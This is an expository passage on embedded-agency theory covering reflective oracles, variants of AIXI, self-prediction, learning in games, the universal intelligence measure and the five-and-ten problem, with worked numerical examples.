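The oracle also handles programs that may never produce an output. Suppose a program outputs 1 with probability 0.3, outputs 0 with probability 0.5 and otherwise runs forever. The oracle must answer yes for any p below 0.3 and no for any p above 0.5. Under a slightly stricter definition, its answers switch from yes to no at a single point in between. An agent can locate that point by repeatedly halving the interval that contains it, and ten queries narrow it down to within 1/1,024. If the answers switch at 0.4, the agent treats the program as if it output 1 with probability 0.4 and 0 with probability 0.6.

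The oracle thus turns every semimeasure into a proper probability measure, so no probability is lost. An agent with a reflective oracle therefore can't represent death as lost probability and would need an explicit percept for it.

Benja Fallenstein, Jessica Taylor and Paul Christiano proved in 2015 that an oracle can follow these rules for all programs at once. Any assignment of probabilities to the oracle's answers determines how every program behaves, and that behaviour determines which answers the rules allow. A fixed-point theorem guarantees that at least one assignment is consistent with the behaviour it produces. The argument is closely related to the proof that Nash equilibria exist.

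This proof gives no way of constructing the oracle. Leike and colleagues supplied one by proving that some reflective oracle is limit computable, meaning a program can approximate its answers by guessing and revising. Their procedure starts from a list of all possible queries. At stage k, it looks for rounded answers to the first k queries that don't conflict with what the programs do in their first k steps. It then tries to extend these answers to one more query, and goes back to change earlier answers if it gets stuck. There are only finitely many options at each stage, so the procedure makes only finitely many substantial changes to each answer.

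Leike and colleagues also proved that a reflective oracle can't serve as a halting oracle. If it could, a program could calculate the limit computable oracle's answer about that program without asking, and then do the opposite of what it predicts. The random answers leave out just enough information to prevent this.

### Reflective AIXI

Fallenstein and colleagues used the oracle to define reflective versions of Solomonoff's predictor and AIXI. The hypotheses in both versions are programs that can flip coins and query the oracle.

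This makes a difference in an environment that always outputs the bit a predictor considers less likely. Anyone with access to a real predictor could build one. Solomonoff's ordinary predictor doesn't have this environment among its hypotheses, so it would keep making large errors. The reflective predictor can learn it. Fallenstein and colleagues state that its predictions converge to the true probabilities in any environment that a program with the oracle can compute. Here, it ends up giving each bit a probability of 1/2.

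For reflective AIXI to be among its own hypotheses, a program with the oracle must also be able to make its choices. Suppose the agent has to choose between actions α and β, whose values V(α) and V(β) lie between 0 and 1. It constructs a program that outputs 1 with probability

(V(α) − V(β) + 1)/2,

and asks the oracle whether this is greater than 1/2. If α is worth 0.7 and β is worth 0.4, the probability is 0.65, so the oracle says yes and the agent takes α. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may answer at random, but then either action is optimal. The oracle's random answers thus remove the obstacle that ties pose for ordinary AIXI.

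Leike and colleagues proved that the resulting agent belongs to the class of policies that programs with the oracle can compute. Environments that contain the agent, or other agents of equal power, are therefore among its hypotheses. This holds for every lower semicomputable prior over the class.

Suppose two such agents play matching pennies and know each other's policies. If Matcher played heads more than half the time, Mismatcher would always play tails. Matcher would then do best by always playing tails, which contradicts the assumption. The same contradiction arises if Matcher plays tails more than half the time, so both must play heads with probability 1/2. Together, the two players recreate the do-the-opposite program. Each player is indifferent between its actions, and the oracle breaks the tie so that the other player is indifferent too.

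Reflective AIXI solves only the computability problem. In V_V's program, where a subroutine takes over from the agent after a certain cycle, the subroutine can now be an exact copy of the agent instead of an approximation. But the agent still can't gain evidence for this program by observing its own actions, because it doesn't weight hypotheses by how well they predict those actions.

### Learning to play against equals

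Wyeth, Hutter, Leike and Taylor (2025) worked out what these agents do when they don't know each other's strategies in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. The table shows the main results for players with a shared reflective oracle.

| What the players know | How they choose | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The game and each other's strategies | Best response to the others | An exact Nash equilibrium exists, and programs with the oracle can play it |
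| A repeated game, but not each other's strategies | Highest expected reward under a broad prior | They eventually play almost as in an approximate Nash equilibrium |
| Neither the game nor that there are other players | Thompson sampling, which adds exploration | The probability that each player's strategy is within ε of the best response approaches 1 |

The result in the second row solves Kalai and Lehrer's original problem. Wyeth and colleagues construct a mixed strategy that gives every strategy in the class at least some fixed fraction of its probability, and prove that this mixture is also in the class. A player who uses it to predict the others therefore always has a grain of truth. The 2016 paper claimed a similar result, but Wyeth and colleagues say its statement and proof were not quite correct. That result also unnecessarily required all players to know that the others were Bayesian.

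They find this result surprising because a Bayesian player never needs to randomise. It takes the action with the highest expected reward, and if several are tied, it can take any of them. Yet in matching pennies, players who care mostly about the next reward come to choose heads about half the time.

Earlier theorems had suggested that this couldn't happen. John Nachbar showed that no class of strategies can meet four plausible conditions at once. One condition is that for every randomising strategy in the class, the class also contains a deterministic strategy that only takes actions to which the randomising one gives at least some minimum probability. The reflective class violates this condition because it contains a strategy that runs through a list of all programs and, in round t, does the opposite of what program t would do. Every deterministic strategy in the class is on the list,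 so in some round it takes an action that the contrary strategy never takes.

Dean Foster and Peyton Young also objected that adding a small random number to each payoff makes exact ties almost never occur, so rational players won't randomise and can't learn to predict each other. Wyeth and colleagues answer that arbitrary real numbers can't occur as payoffs in their class, and that the oracle has enough influence on the players' beliefs to make two actions exactly equal in value. This answers the objection for the ideal players, but their equilibrium depends on exact ties, and a physical approximation of the oracle could only produce near-ties.

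The third row needs exploration because a bad prior can still trap agents that don't know the game. In an example from Leike and colleagues, Matcher repeats the sequence heads, heads, tails, and Mismatcher always plays heads. Matcher averages a reward of 2/3 and Mismatcher averages 1/3. Either could win every round by adapting to the other, but each has a dogmatic prior that predicts hell if it departs from its current policy, so neither changes. A grain of truth doesn't help, because the players never try the actions their priors are wrong about.

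Thompson sampling avoids this problem by having the agent draw one environment at random according to its current beliefs, act for a while as if that environment were certain, and then draw again. Eventually, it acts on the hypothesis that there is no hell. The agents still don't learn what would happen after moves that nobody makes, so their strategies may not be good responses in those situations.

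### Self-AIXI

Self-AIXI, an agent that learns to predict its own policy, came out of practical work on game-playing programs. Systems such as AlphaZero and MuZero search through possible futures to find good moves, then train a network to predict the moves the search would choose, so that later searches need less computation. Catt, Grau Moya and colleagues defined Self-AIXI in *Self-Predictive Universal AI* (2023) to study this kind of learning in an idealized form.

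Self-AIXI keeps two separate mixtures. One is a mixture of environments, ξ, which it updates on its percepts as AIXI does. The other is a mixture of policies, ζ, which it updates on its own actions. It then takes the action

aₜ = arg max_a Q(a),

where Q(a) is the expected future reward if the agent takes action a now, the environment responds as ξ predicts and the agent later acts as ζ predicts. Self-AIXI therefore forecasts its later choices, whereas AIXI plans them.

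The agent can still improve over time. The action it takes is at least as good as the average action ζ predicted. That action becomes new data for ζ, which then predicts slightly better behaviour, and the next choice builds on the improved prediction. In a small set of experiments, an approximation of Self-AIXI outperformed an approximation of AIXI in three environments and matched it in two.

Catt and colleagues prove that Self-AIXI's expected performance and its universal intelligence score for the remaining future both converge to AIXI's. In outline, the agent learns to predict its own behaviour, so eventually it can't expect to gain much by changing any single action. If no single change helps much, its whole policy should be close to optimal.

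One of the proof's two assumptions is that Self-AIXI's own policy is among the policies it considers, but Catt and colleagues give no class of policies for which this is true. Wyeth and colleagues provide one, the class of programs with access to a shared reflective oracle. If the policies and environments that Self-AIXI considers are programs of this kind, its own policy is too.

The other assumption, which Catt and colleagues call being "sensible off-policy", concerns actions that the agent doesn't take. After each available action, the agent's later behaviour could fall short of the best possible behaviour by some amount. On average, the largest of these shortfalls must not be much larger than the shortfall after the action the agent takes. If each reward counts 0.95 times as much as the one before it, the largest shortfall can be at most about 5% larger.

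Catt and colleagues expect this assumption to hold except in exotic cases. Wyeth objects that it nearly assumes the conclusion, and Wyeth and colleagues note that nobody has shown it to hold for any combination of policies and environments.

The 2025 paper also reports an error in the formula for Q(a). As printed, the formula doesn't update the policy mixture on the action the agent is considering. When the agent considers an action, it should give more weight to policies that would take that action, because those policies are more likely to be choosing its later actions.

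### Sink or swim

In an example that Wyeth credits to a researcher called Diffractor, an agent on an island wants to get to another one, though it would much rather stay put than drown. It swims well enough to reach the other island easily, but once in the water, it could also choose to sink. The best plan is to jump in and swim.

Suppose reaching the other island is worth 1, staying is worth 0.9 and drowning is worth 0. AIXI assumes that it will make the best choice in the water, so if it knows these values, it jumps. Self-AIXI estimates the probability that it will swim once it is in the water. If its estimate is 0.5, jumping is worth only 0.5, so it stays. It would jump only if its estimate were above 0.9.

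If the agent did jump, it would compare swimming with sinking and swim. But it has never been in the water, so it has no record of its own behaviour there, and it won't get one while it stays on land. By its own forecast, its behaviour falls short of the best by 0.1 if it stays and by 0.5 if it jumps. This is far beyond the 5% margin, so the example violates the assumption in the convergence proof.

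Any Bayesian agent can avoid a harmless action because it wrongly believes the action is a trap. Here, the supposed trap is the agent's own next decision. A designer could remove this distrust by making the agent plan all its later actions, as AIXI does. But the agent would then also trust itself in the radioactive room, where its choices do go wrong. Wyeth thinks some trade-off of this kind is unavoidable.

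### Self-reflective AIXI

Wyeth's self-reflective AIXI, which he described in July 2025, applies a single universal prior to the whole sequence of its actions and percepts. Joint AIXI does the same, but the hypotheses of self-reflective AIXI are programs with access to a reflective oracle. The agent chooses the action after which it expects the most future reward, and it predicts its later actions instead of planning them.

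With the oracle, the agent's own policy is one of its hypotheses, so the standard convergence theorems apply to its actions as well as its percepts.

This agent can also learn to cope with action corruption, as in the radioactive room. Wyeth shows that if the corruption always leaves every action with some fixed minimum probability, the agent's estimates of its actions' values converge to the true ones. In the limit, it therefore chooses nearly optimal actions whenever it has control. Wyeth acknowledges that this condition amounts to free exploration, since the random slips make the agent try every action.

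Wyeth found that, with a reflective oracle, a joint belief gives every history the same probability as Self-AIXI's separate beliefs about its policy and environment, up to a constant factor. A program can combine Self-AIXI's policy mixture and environment mixture into one distribution over histories, which is one of the joint agent's hypotheses. Conversely, one can split the joint belief into a policy and an environment, which are among Self-AIXI's hypotheses. An agent that starts with separate beliefs can therefore approximately learn that it is embedded, and an agent with a joint belief can learn that it isn't.

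Wyeth also wanted to show that self-reflective AIXI behaves like AIXI when it has good reason to trust itself. In a note added to the post, he says that his main theorem is broken. It states that an agent in a deterministic environment is nearly optimal if it gives a weight of at least 1 − δ, for a small enough δ, to the hypothesis that it will keep following its own decision rule. The proof fails because the agent can underestimate the value of actions it doesn't take. He thinks a specially chosen "cooperative" oracle might repair it, but doubts that the theorem is true as stated.

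Sink or swim illustrates how self-trust can fail. Suppose the agent is 99% sure that it follows its own decision rule, and that this rule keeps it on the island. That hypothesis gives jumping a probability of 0, so it loses all its weight when the agent considers jumping and updates on the jump. The remaining 1% of the prior then determines what the agent expects to do in the water. If most of that 1% predicts sinking, the agent stays, which is consistent with the rule. Raising the agent's initial confidence from 99% to 99.9% makes no difference, because updating on the jump still eliminates the hypothesis.

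A similar question arises if the agent reads its own source code and becomes almost certain of its next action. To evaluate any other action, it must then suppose that something extremely improbable has happened. The calculation never divides by zero, because the prior gives every finite history a nonzero probability. But Wyeth leaves open how the agent behaves when some of these probabilities become very small.

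### Playing against a twin

*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, a November 2025 paper by Hutter and other researchers, most of them at Google, applies self-prediction to groups of learning agents. Standard reinforcement learning improves a policy based on what worked in the past. Past results are a poor guide when the other agents are also learning, because their behaviour keeps changing. An agent that tries to predict them has to consider that they are also predicting it.

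The paper's "embedded Bayesian agents" have whole universes as their hypotheses. These universes include the agent itself and may include other agents and how they learn. The agent can choose actions by planning ahead, or by learning to predict an improved policy, as Self-AIXI does. The paper first studies how such agents behave if the true universe is among their hypotheses, and then constructs agents for which this is true.

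The consequences are clearest in the twin prisoner's dilemma, where two copies of the same agent play each other. With the payoffs from the earlier example, suppose the agent thinks that its twin will make the same choice with probability c. If it treats its own choice as evidence about the twin's, then

- cooperating is worth c · 3/4;
- defecting is worth c · 1/4 + (1 − c) · 1 = 1 − c · 3/4.

Cooperating is better if c is greater than 2/3. If the agent is certain that its twin will match it, cooperation is worth 3/4 and defection 1/4.

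An agent that considers only what its choice causes will defect. If the twin cooperates with fixed probability p, cooperating is worth p · 3/4 and defecting is worth p · 3/4 + 1/4, so defecting is better by 1/4 whatever p is. Mutual defection is therefore the only Nash equilibrium of a single round, even between perfect copies.

The agent doesn't have to know in advance that its opponent is a copy. The paper proves that under a universal prior over universes, an agent's policy always carries some information about its environment. This is because similar agents take fewer bits to describe together than unrelated ones. Suppose each agent takes 1,000 bits to describe. Two unrelated agents add about 2,000 bits to the description of a universe, but two copies add only about 1,000, plus a short instruction to use the same program twice. The prior therefore gives vastly more weight to the universe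 with two copies.

This is a good reason to expect similar agents to behave alike, but it doesn't guarantee cooperation, because the information could be too slight to raise c above 2/3. It also doesn't settle how an agent should decide. A causal decision theorist can agree that the twin will probably make the same choice and still favor defecting, because it earns 1/4 more whatever the twin does. The paper argues in reply that an agent that is part of its world should treat its own deliberation as evidence about others who deliberate in the same way. Whether that answers the objection depends on the long dispute between evidential and causal decision theory, which the mathematics can't resolve.

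The paper introduces two new kinds of equilibrium for agents that reason this way. In an embedded equilibrium, each agent's policy is the best one given how similar the agents really are, while in a subjective embedded equilibrium, it is the best one given what the agent believes about itself and the others. The paper proves that embedded Bayesian agents converge to within a small margin of a subjective embedded equilibrium if the true universe is among their hypotheses.

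The proof covers only the subjective version, which allows lasting mistakes. Agents that have always defected can predict each other perfectly and still be wrong about what would have happened if one of them had cooperated. For the same reason, it matters whether an agent starts with joint or separate beliefs, even though Wyeth showed that the two agree up to a constant factor. The effect of that factor fades only where evidence comes in, and a player who never cooperates gets no evidence about how its twin would respond to cooperation.

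The paper uses reflective oracles to ensure that the universal version of the agent has the true universe among its hypotheses. The agents can then predict each other consistently, including each other's predictions about predictions, without an infinite regress. The paper also draws a link to current AI systems, since a language model that acts in the world has usually learned to predict both its own outputs and what it receives in response.

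The table compares the agents in this line of work.

| Agent | Can an agent of equal power be in its environment? | Does it predict its own actions? | Can its actions be evidence about the rest of the world? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIXI | No | No | No |
| Reflective AIXI | Yes | No | No |
| Self-AIXI | Yes, with a reflective oracle | Yes | Not directly, because it updates its two mixtures separately |
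| Self-reflective AIXI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Universal embedded agent | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Which oracle, and who could run it?

Many different reflective oracles exist, and the choice can change what the agents do. Consider a program that asks whether it outputs 1 with probability greater than 1/2, then outputs 1 if the answer is yes and 0 if it is no. An oracle that always answers yes is correct, because the program then always outputs 1. Always answering no is also correct, as is answering by a fair coin flip, and the rules don't favour any of the three. Similarly, if two drivers only want to choose the same side of the road, one oracle may lead them both to choose the left and another may lead them both to choose the right.

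The theorems about games therefore assume that all players use the same oracle. Wyeth and colleagues find this assumption hard to justify for separate agents in the real world. They suggest, more speculatively, that it might suit members of a common culture or parts of a single mind. The assumption is easier to defend when an agent uses the oracle only to predict itself and an environment that doesn't use one, because no other agent then needs the same oracle. Approximating the oracle doesn't remove the problem, because two machines that search for consistent answers in different orders might settle on different ones. It is still an open question how special reflective oracles are among the possible solutions to the grain of truth problem.

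These agents also need unlimited computation. Fallenstein and colleagues point out that the real world doesn't contain reflective oracles, and that real systems will have to be uncertain about mathematical facts when they predict one another. An agent with the oracle never has to guess the result of a calculation it can't finish, as a person does, and it has no use for a calculator or notepad. Wyeth no longer expects the theory of AIXI to deal with limited computing power directly. He treats unlimited embedded agents as a separate and perhaps easier question, but admits that it may not have a well-defined answer. One could study ever more powerful agents in ever larger worlds, but the result might depend on how fast the agents' power and the worlds' size each grow.

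For a related reason, the theory doesn't explain self-improvement. Wyeth considers reflective oracles a reasonable model of agents that reason about others of similar or lower intelligence, but an agent that designs a better successor has to reason about something more intelligent than itself. In this framework, every agent has the same oracle and already uses it to find the best action according to its beliefs, so more computing power wouldn't improve its choices. A real machine could gain a great deal from better hardware or a faster algorithm, and would have to judge that gain before it knew what the improved version would do.

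## Can an agent be maximally intelligent by the measure and still act irrationally?

An agent can have the highest universal intelligence and still act irrationally, if acting irrationally means losing utility that it could have obtained by using its own evidence. The universal intelligence measure, Υ, gives the same score to any two agents that behave alike when nothing interferes with their actions, even if one handles interference far better. AIXI has the highest score but handles interference badly. By an older standard, under which rationality requires only that an agent's choices fit its beliefs, AIXI can't act irrationally.

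### Three standards of rationality

The older standard comes from decision theory. In the 1940s, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences between gambles with stated probabilities meet a few consistency conditions acts as if maximising expected utility. In 1954, Leonard Savage extended the result to gambles without stated probabilities by deriving the probabilities from the agent's own choices. Neither theorem requires the probabilities to be accurate. Someone who is certain that a fair coin will land heads, and bets a house on it, can meet every condition.

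A second standard concerns the beliefs themselves. The agent should give the true hypothesis a probability above zero. That probability can be tiny, because evidence can raise it. But Bayes's rule updates a probability by multiplying it, so a hypothesis that starts at zero stays there whatever the agent sees.

The third standard is the utility the agent obtains in the actual world. We can leave out luck by averaging over the possible outcomes, using their true probabilities. The dim player who survives Legg and Hutter's game with the $10 notes by missing an obvious pattern then gets no credit for a method that usually fails.

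Philosophers disagree about whether the third standard measures rationality at all. In one version of Newcomb's Problem, a very reliable predictor sets out two transparent boxes. One holds $1,000. The other holds $1 million only if the predictor expected the player to leave the $1,000 behind on seeing both boxes full. In *On Functional Decision Theory*, the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz thinks it is rational to take both boxes, because this always yields $1,000 more than taking one. He accepts that most people who take both leave with $1,000, while almost everyone who takes one leaves with $1 million. He is answering Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that we should judge a pattern of behaviour by how good it is for the agent.

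Both sides of this dispute can attribute AIXI's losses to a mistake. The robot that keeps returning to the radioactive room would get more reward by walking into the other room, and no predictor is rewarding or punishing it for its character.

AIXI meets the first standard by definition, since it takes the action with the highest expected reward under its universal prior. It would still meet that standard with a dogmatic prior that made it do nothing.

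AIXI also meets the second standard if it stands outside a computable world, because its mixture gives every such world some weight. It fails if it is part of the world. Wyeth and Hutter call this situation unrealizable, because a process outside the agent's hypotheses generates the history of actions and percepts. Letting the agent predict its own actions isn't enough to fix this. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* points out that even when joint AIXI interacts with a lower semicomputable environment, nothing guarantees that the sequence they produce together is among joint AIXI's hypotheses.

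The failure can occur without raising deep questions of computability. When standard AIXI plans a shift in the radioactive room, it ignores the possibility that it will slip later, however often it has slipped before.

An agent that fails the second standard can still meet the third, just as people have prospered with false theories of the mind. But there is no guarantee that experience will correct the agent's errors, including the harmful ones.

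### The same score, different rewards

The definitions of standard AIXI and hardened AIXI imply that they have the same Υ. Hardened AIXI recomputes its past choices and attributes any difference from the recorded actions to the environment. It can therefore act differently from standard AIXI only after a history containing an action it would not have chosen.

No such history can arise in the environments that count towards Υ. There, the action that the agent chooses is always the action that enters the history, so the recomputed choices match the record and both agents take the same next action. An agent's value in an environment depends only on what it does after histories it can reach there. If π is standard AIXI and π_H is hardened AIXI, then for every environment μ in the class E,

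V(π_H, μ) = V(π, μ), and therefore Υ(π_H) = Υ(π).

If one of them has the top score, so does the other.

Suppose some physical process changes the agent's choices. In the radioactive room, scrubbing the floor earns a reward of 1, but radiation spoils half of the attempts. The other room reliably gives a reward of 0.7. The table shows each agent's reward per shift after it has had time to learn.

| What the radiation does | Record after a spoiled attempt | Standard AIXI earns | Hardened AIXI earns | Does the case count towards Υ? |
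|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| Disturbs the arm after the choice has entered the record | "Scrub", reward 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 | Yes |
| Changes the choice before it enters the record | "Useless movement", reward 0 | 0.5 | 0.7 | No |

The radiation does equal damage in the second and third rows. In the second, standard AIXI sees that scrubbing often fails and goes to the other room. In the third, it sees nothing wrong and goes back. The measure includes radioactive rooms, but only those in which the agent has a correct record of what it chose.

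The difference would be much larger if the radiation spoiled 99% of the choices. A standard AIXI that had already learned that scrubbing is rewarded would then keep returning for an average reward of 0.01 per shift, a seventieth of what hardened AIXI would get.

This failure comes from standard AIXI's definition, not from bad luck. Hardened AIXI starts from the same prior, can receive the same percepts, and is no harder to approximate. Standard AIXI could have worked out what it had chosen in the past, but its definition prevents it from using that information.

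The first standard even favours the agent that earns less here. After a spoiled shift, standard AIXI still picks the best action according to its hypotheses and the recorded history. Hardened AIXI earns more, but it ignores the recorded actions, so its choice may be inferior by that calculation.

### What a top score leaves open

Alexander, Castaneda and colleagues generalize the equal-score argument in *Extending Environments to Measure Self-reflection in Reinforcement Learning* (2021). They call a history possible for an agent if the agent would have taken every action in it. Two agents are "traditionally equivalent" if they act alike after every history possible for one of them. They say that Υ clearly gives such agents the same score.

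They also describe the reality check, a way to modify any agent. The modified agent first checks whether it would have taken every action in its record. If so, it acts as the original agent would. If not, it repeats one fixed action forever. They prove that this change makes no difference in any ordinary environment, because the check never fails there.

Applying the reality check to AIXI produces an agent that has the highest possible Υ but freezes after a single corrupted action. If each action has a one-in-a-million chance of being corrupted, this agent has a 63% chance of freezing within its first million cycles. Another top-scoring agent could respond to its first corrupted action by walking off a cliff. A top score therefore does not determine what an agent does after the first interference, and standard AIXI is far from the worst possibility.

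Alexander and colleagues designed a second measure, Υ_ext, whose environments can simulate the agent and base rewards on what it would do in situations that never arise. In one example, an agent finds a button in a quarter of the rooms. Pressing the button earns 1, and leaving it alone loses 1. In a room without a button, the agent loses 1 if it would have pressed one and earns 1 if it would not have. An agent that presses every button averages 0.25 − 0.75 = −0.5 per room, and one that never presses averages 0.5. Four standard learning algorithms scored between −0.50 and −0.24 over 100,000 steps. They learned from the rewards for pressing, but three quarters of the rewards depended on whether they would have pressed a button that was not there.

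Alexander and colleagues prove that, for at least one reference machine, Υ_ext can give different scores to traditionally equivalent agents. Its environments could also test how agents handle action corruption. For example, an environment could simulate a copy of the agent in the radioactive room, replace half of the copy's actions, and give the real agent whatever reward the copy earned. This would distinguish computable agents that handle corruption well from those that don't. But Alexander and colleagues define Υ_ext only for computable agents, so AIXI, which is incomputable, has no score.

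Υ_ext is also too broad as a test of rationality. Another of its environments rewards an agent for acting as it would if its history had run backwards, and doing badly there is hardly a mistake. Newcomb's Problem also fits into the framework, and Alexander and colleagues note that taking one box is clearly the best strategy there. Using the measure therefore settles the dispute between Schwarz and his opponents by results alone.

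### Does the measure already count destruction?

Someone could object that Υ doesn't need environments that tamper with the agent, because it already penalises self-destruction. Its sum includes environments in which dropping an anvil leads to a reward of 0 forever, so an agent that drops the anvil there gets a lower score.

This objection is largely right about complete destruction. The reward is an endless run of zeros whether the anvil stopped the agent from choosing or the world stopped responding to its choices, so the environment represents the payoff of destruction without representing the cause. An agent that crushes its own computer because it is careless about anvils in general can therefore lose score in the ordinary way.

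The missing cause matters when the agent has to learn from smaller accidents. Under one of AIXI's hypotheses about the radioactive room, half of all attempts to scrub will fail, which gives the correct payoff. But the corrupted attempts enter the record as other actions, so the evidence of corruption counts against that hypothesis.

AIXI therefore has two kinds of blind spot. Some possibilities aren't among its hypotheses. Others are included, but its experience can't raise their weight and may even lower it.

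| Possibility | Is it among AIXI's hypotheses? | What can AIXI learn about it? |
|---|---|---|
| Dropping the anvil leads to a reward of 0 forever | Yes | It can generalise from lesser damage that it has survived |
| The arm carries out only half of the recorded choices | Yes | It learns this in the normal way |
| A computable program will take over after AIXI's next action | Yes | Its observations don't change this hypothesis's weight relative to the same world without a takeover |
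| Something changes half of AIXI's choices before they enter the record | Only the payoff | Its record counts against the correct payoff |
| The world contains another AIXI, which watches it | No | It may fit the other's past choices, but nothing guarantees good predictions |

A better prior or careful teaching may help when AIXI merely fails to learn something. If AIXI can't represent it at all, only a different definition of the agent helps. Examples are hardened AIXI, for computable corruption, and a definition that uses a reflective oracle, for a second AIXI.

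Critics sometimes put too much in the second category. AIXI can't represent a change to the rule by which it is currently choosing. But it can represent a world in which a computable program soon takes over and engineers later improve that program, though it can't represent that the program is AIXI. *Space-Time Embedded Intelligence* (Orseau and Ring, 2012) therefore goes too far in stating that AIXI can't predict, even in principle, that people will update its source code, for example to give it new sensors.

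### Scoring bits inside the world

If the trouble comes from treating the agent as outside the world, one can instead score agents as parts of it. Orseau and Ring, who had earlier devised the delusion box, tried this by removing the boundary between agent and world in stages.

| Stage | What the world can do to the agent | What computes the agent |
|---|---|---|
| Universal intelligence | Send it percepts | Anything, without limits |
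| Bounded optimality | Send it percepts | A particular machine with limited time and memory |
| Space embedding | Read and rewrite its code and memory | An unlimited device outside the world |
| Space-time embedding | Read, rewrite and run its code | The world itself |

Bounded optimality is the computer scientist Stuart Russell's idea that one should look for the best program for a given machine. At each step, the program runs for a fixed time, say a hundredth of a second, and the machine takes a default action if the program hasn't produced one. Orseau and Ring combine this with Υ and let the program choose its own successor at every step, within the same limits. The agent can then improve its code, but the world still can't change that code.

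In the space-embedded version, the agent proposes its next code, but the environment determines what that code will be. An environment can therefore treat two agents differently because their code differs, even if they would always act alike. Orseau and Ring use this to show that no reward-seeking agent is eventually as good as every other agent in all environments. For any agent, there is an environment that gives it a reward of 0 at every step and gives all other agents a reward of 1. One agent can still have the highest weighted average reward across environments.

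In the last stage, the agent is a region of the world's memory. Let π₁ be the bits in that region at the start and πₜ its contents at step t. Designers can choose up to l bits for π₁, and the world does the rest. The value of a sequence of contents is

V(π₁…πₜ₋₁) = Σ_πₜ ρ(πₜ | π₁…πₜ₋₁) · [γₜ · u(π₁…πₜ) + V(π₁…πₜ)],

and the best agent is the π₁ of at most l bits for which V(π₁) is highest. Here, ρ is the probability of what the world will do to the region, u assigns a utility to what has happened there so far, and the weights γₜ sum to 1.

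AIXI's formula alternates between averaging over percepts and maximising over actions. This formula maximises only once, before the first step, when somebody picks the bits of the starting program, and after that it only averages. The length limit applies only to that choice, since the agent may later grow, shrink or move to another part of memory if the world allows it. Orseau and Ring include the limit because the best starting program might otherwise be infinitely long.

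Orseau and Ring illustrate the formula with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by simple rules. The agent is a block of cells containing a pattern they call its heart, and its utility is 1 as long as the heart is intact. Moving patterns called gliders can come from outside and destroy the heart. Orseau and Ring suggest that if l is large enough, the agent may need to learn about its surroundings and react to them in sophisticated ways.

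We can calculate a much smaller case by hand. Suppose the designers control two bits, of which the first is a heart and the second is a shield. A glider arrives in each of three steps, and each step has weight 1/3. An exposed heart survives each glider with probability 0.5, and a shielded one with probability 0.9.

| Starting bits | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | Heart with shield | (0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729)/3 ≈ 0.81 |
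| 10 | Heart without shield | (0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125)/3 ≈ 0.29 |
| 01 or 00 | No heart | 0 |

The shielded heart wins, although it neither perceives nor decides anything.

AIXI can't win this contest because it has no finite program, so no choice of l bits can produce it. Orseau and Ring observe that an actual machine built to maximise Υ would compute forever and never act. An approximation such as AIXItl can be written in l bits if l is large enough, but it has to run inside the world, and gliders keep arriving while it works through all its candidate programs. A short program that reacts quickly and well could easily score higher.

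The formula also avoids the problem of self-reference, because nobody has to specify how an agent should reason about its own reasoning. One evaluates every possible set of starting bits, including those that reason about themselves, and picks the best. But nobody can carry out this evaluation, and Orseau and Ring admit that we know far too little about ρ, which stands for the universe we live in.

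### Too few assumptions?

Wyeth and Hutter grant that space-time embedding seems to capture every problem of embedded agents, but it assumes so little that they aren't convinced it is a useful theory of intelligence. The shielded heart illustrates the problem, because the formula gives a high score to any arrangement of bits that leads to good results, whether or not it does so through intelligence.

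Wyeth develops the objection in *Action theory is not policy theory is not agent theory* by separating three questions: which action is best, which policy is best if others may be able to read it, and which thing would be best to build. He thinks the last question has no general answer like AIXI, because the best thing to build depends on the details of the universe and may be something that isn't smart, such as a boat if a flood is coming.

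In a sequel, *What makes a theory of intelligence useful?*, he adds that the best bits depend on the kind of computer the world resembles. The best agent for the Game of Life probably looks nothing like the best one for a Turing machine, just as a program written for one operating system may not run on another. Υ also depends on the reference machine, but changing that machine only reweights the environments and leaves each policy intact. In Orseau and Ring's framework, changing the world can turn a brilliant program into meaningless bits. Wyeth also knows of no algorithms that the framework has inspired.

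Orseau and Ring have a partial answer. They don't need one agent for all possible worlds, because ρ can include everything we know about ours. They say ρ is probably best thought of as a universal prior biased by all our relevant knowledge. With such a ρ, the formula describes what a builder of machines wants, which is the best program of a given size for this universe. But most of the difficulty then lies in ρ, and the formula doesn't show how to find either ρ or the program.

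Υ describes something recognisable as intelligence but ignores part of what determines an agent's results. Orseau and Ring's measure counts all the results, but it can give the top score to a wall.

### What is the best action for an agent inside its world?

Orseau and Ring's formula has no maximisation over actions because the world computes everything the agent does. They conclude that only the people who write the initial program genuinely choose, but note that these programmers are part of the world too. This makes it hard to say what an embedded agent's best action would be.

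Demski and Garrabrant use two players, Alexei and Emmy, to explain the difficulty. Alexei plays a video game from outside, so he can treat it as a function from button presses to scores. He compares the scores that different button presses would produce and picks the highest. Emmy lives inside her world, and her action is one of the facts about it. She will take only one action, and it is unclear what it means for that action to be better than others that never happen.

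They use the five-and-ten problem to show that this can cause real errors. An agent can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill, and it wants as much money as possible. It knows its own source code and the code of its simple world, which gives it the value of the bill it takes. Before acting, it spends a long time searching for proofs about the outcome of each choice. If it finds a proof that taking the $5 leads to more money than taking the $10, it takes the $5. Otherwise, it takes the $10.

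Suppose that this sentence, P, has a proof: "If the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets $0." Given enough time, the agent finds the proof and takes the $5. The first half of P is then true, and so is the second, because in logic an "if" statement counts as true whenever its condition is false, and the agent doesn't take the $10. So if P has a proof, P is true.

The agent can follow this reasoning about its own code, so it can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true". A theorem by the logician Martin Löb states that if one can prove this, one can prove P itself. P therefore has a proof, and the agent finds it and takes the $5.

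Every step in this argument is valid. The agent turns down the $10 because it can prove that taking it would earn nothing, and it can prove this only because it turns the money down. More thought doesn't help, because a longer search lets the agent find the proof.

An agent that uses probabilities has a related problem. If it is certain that it will take the $5, the probability of taking the $10 is 0, so calculating what would follow from taking the $10 means dividing by zero. A little uncertainty about the hardware, which some people suggest as a solution, doesn't always solve this. In an example from Demski and Garrabrant, a robot is confident that it nearly always takes the left path. It could go right only if a cosmic ray damaged its circuits, and it would then be insane. The robot therefore expects disaster if it goes right, so it goes left, even if a healthy robot would do better on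 the right. Making the robot take each action with some small probability helps more, because it then experiences going right while healthy.

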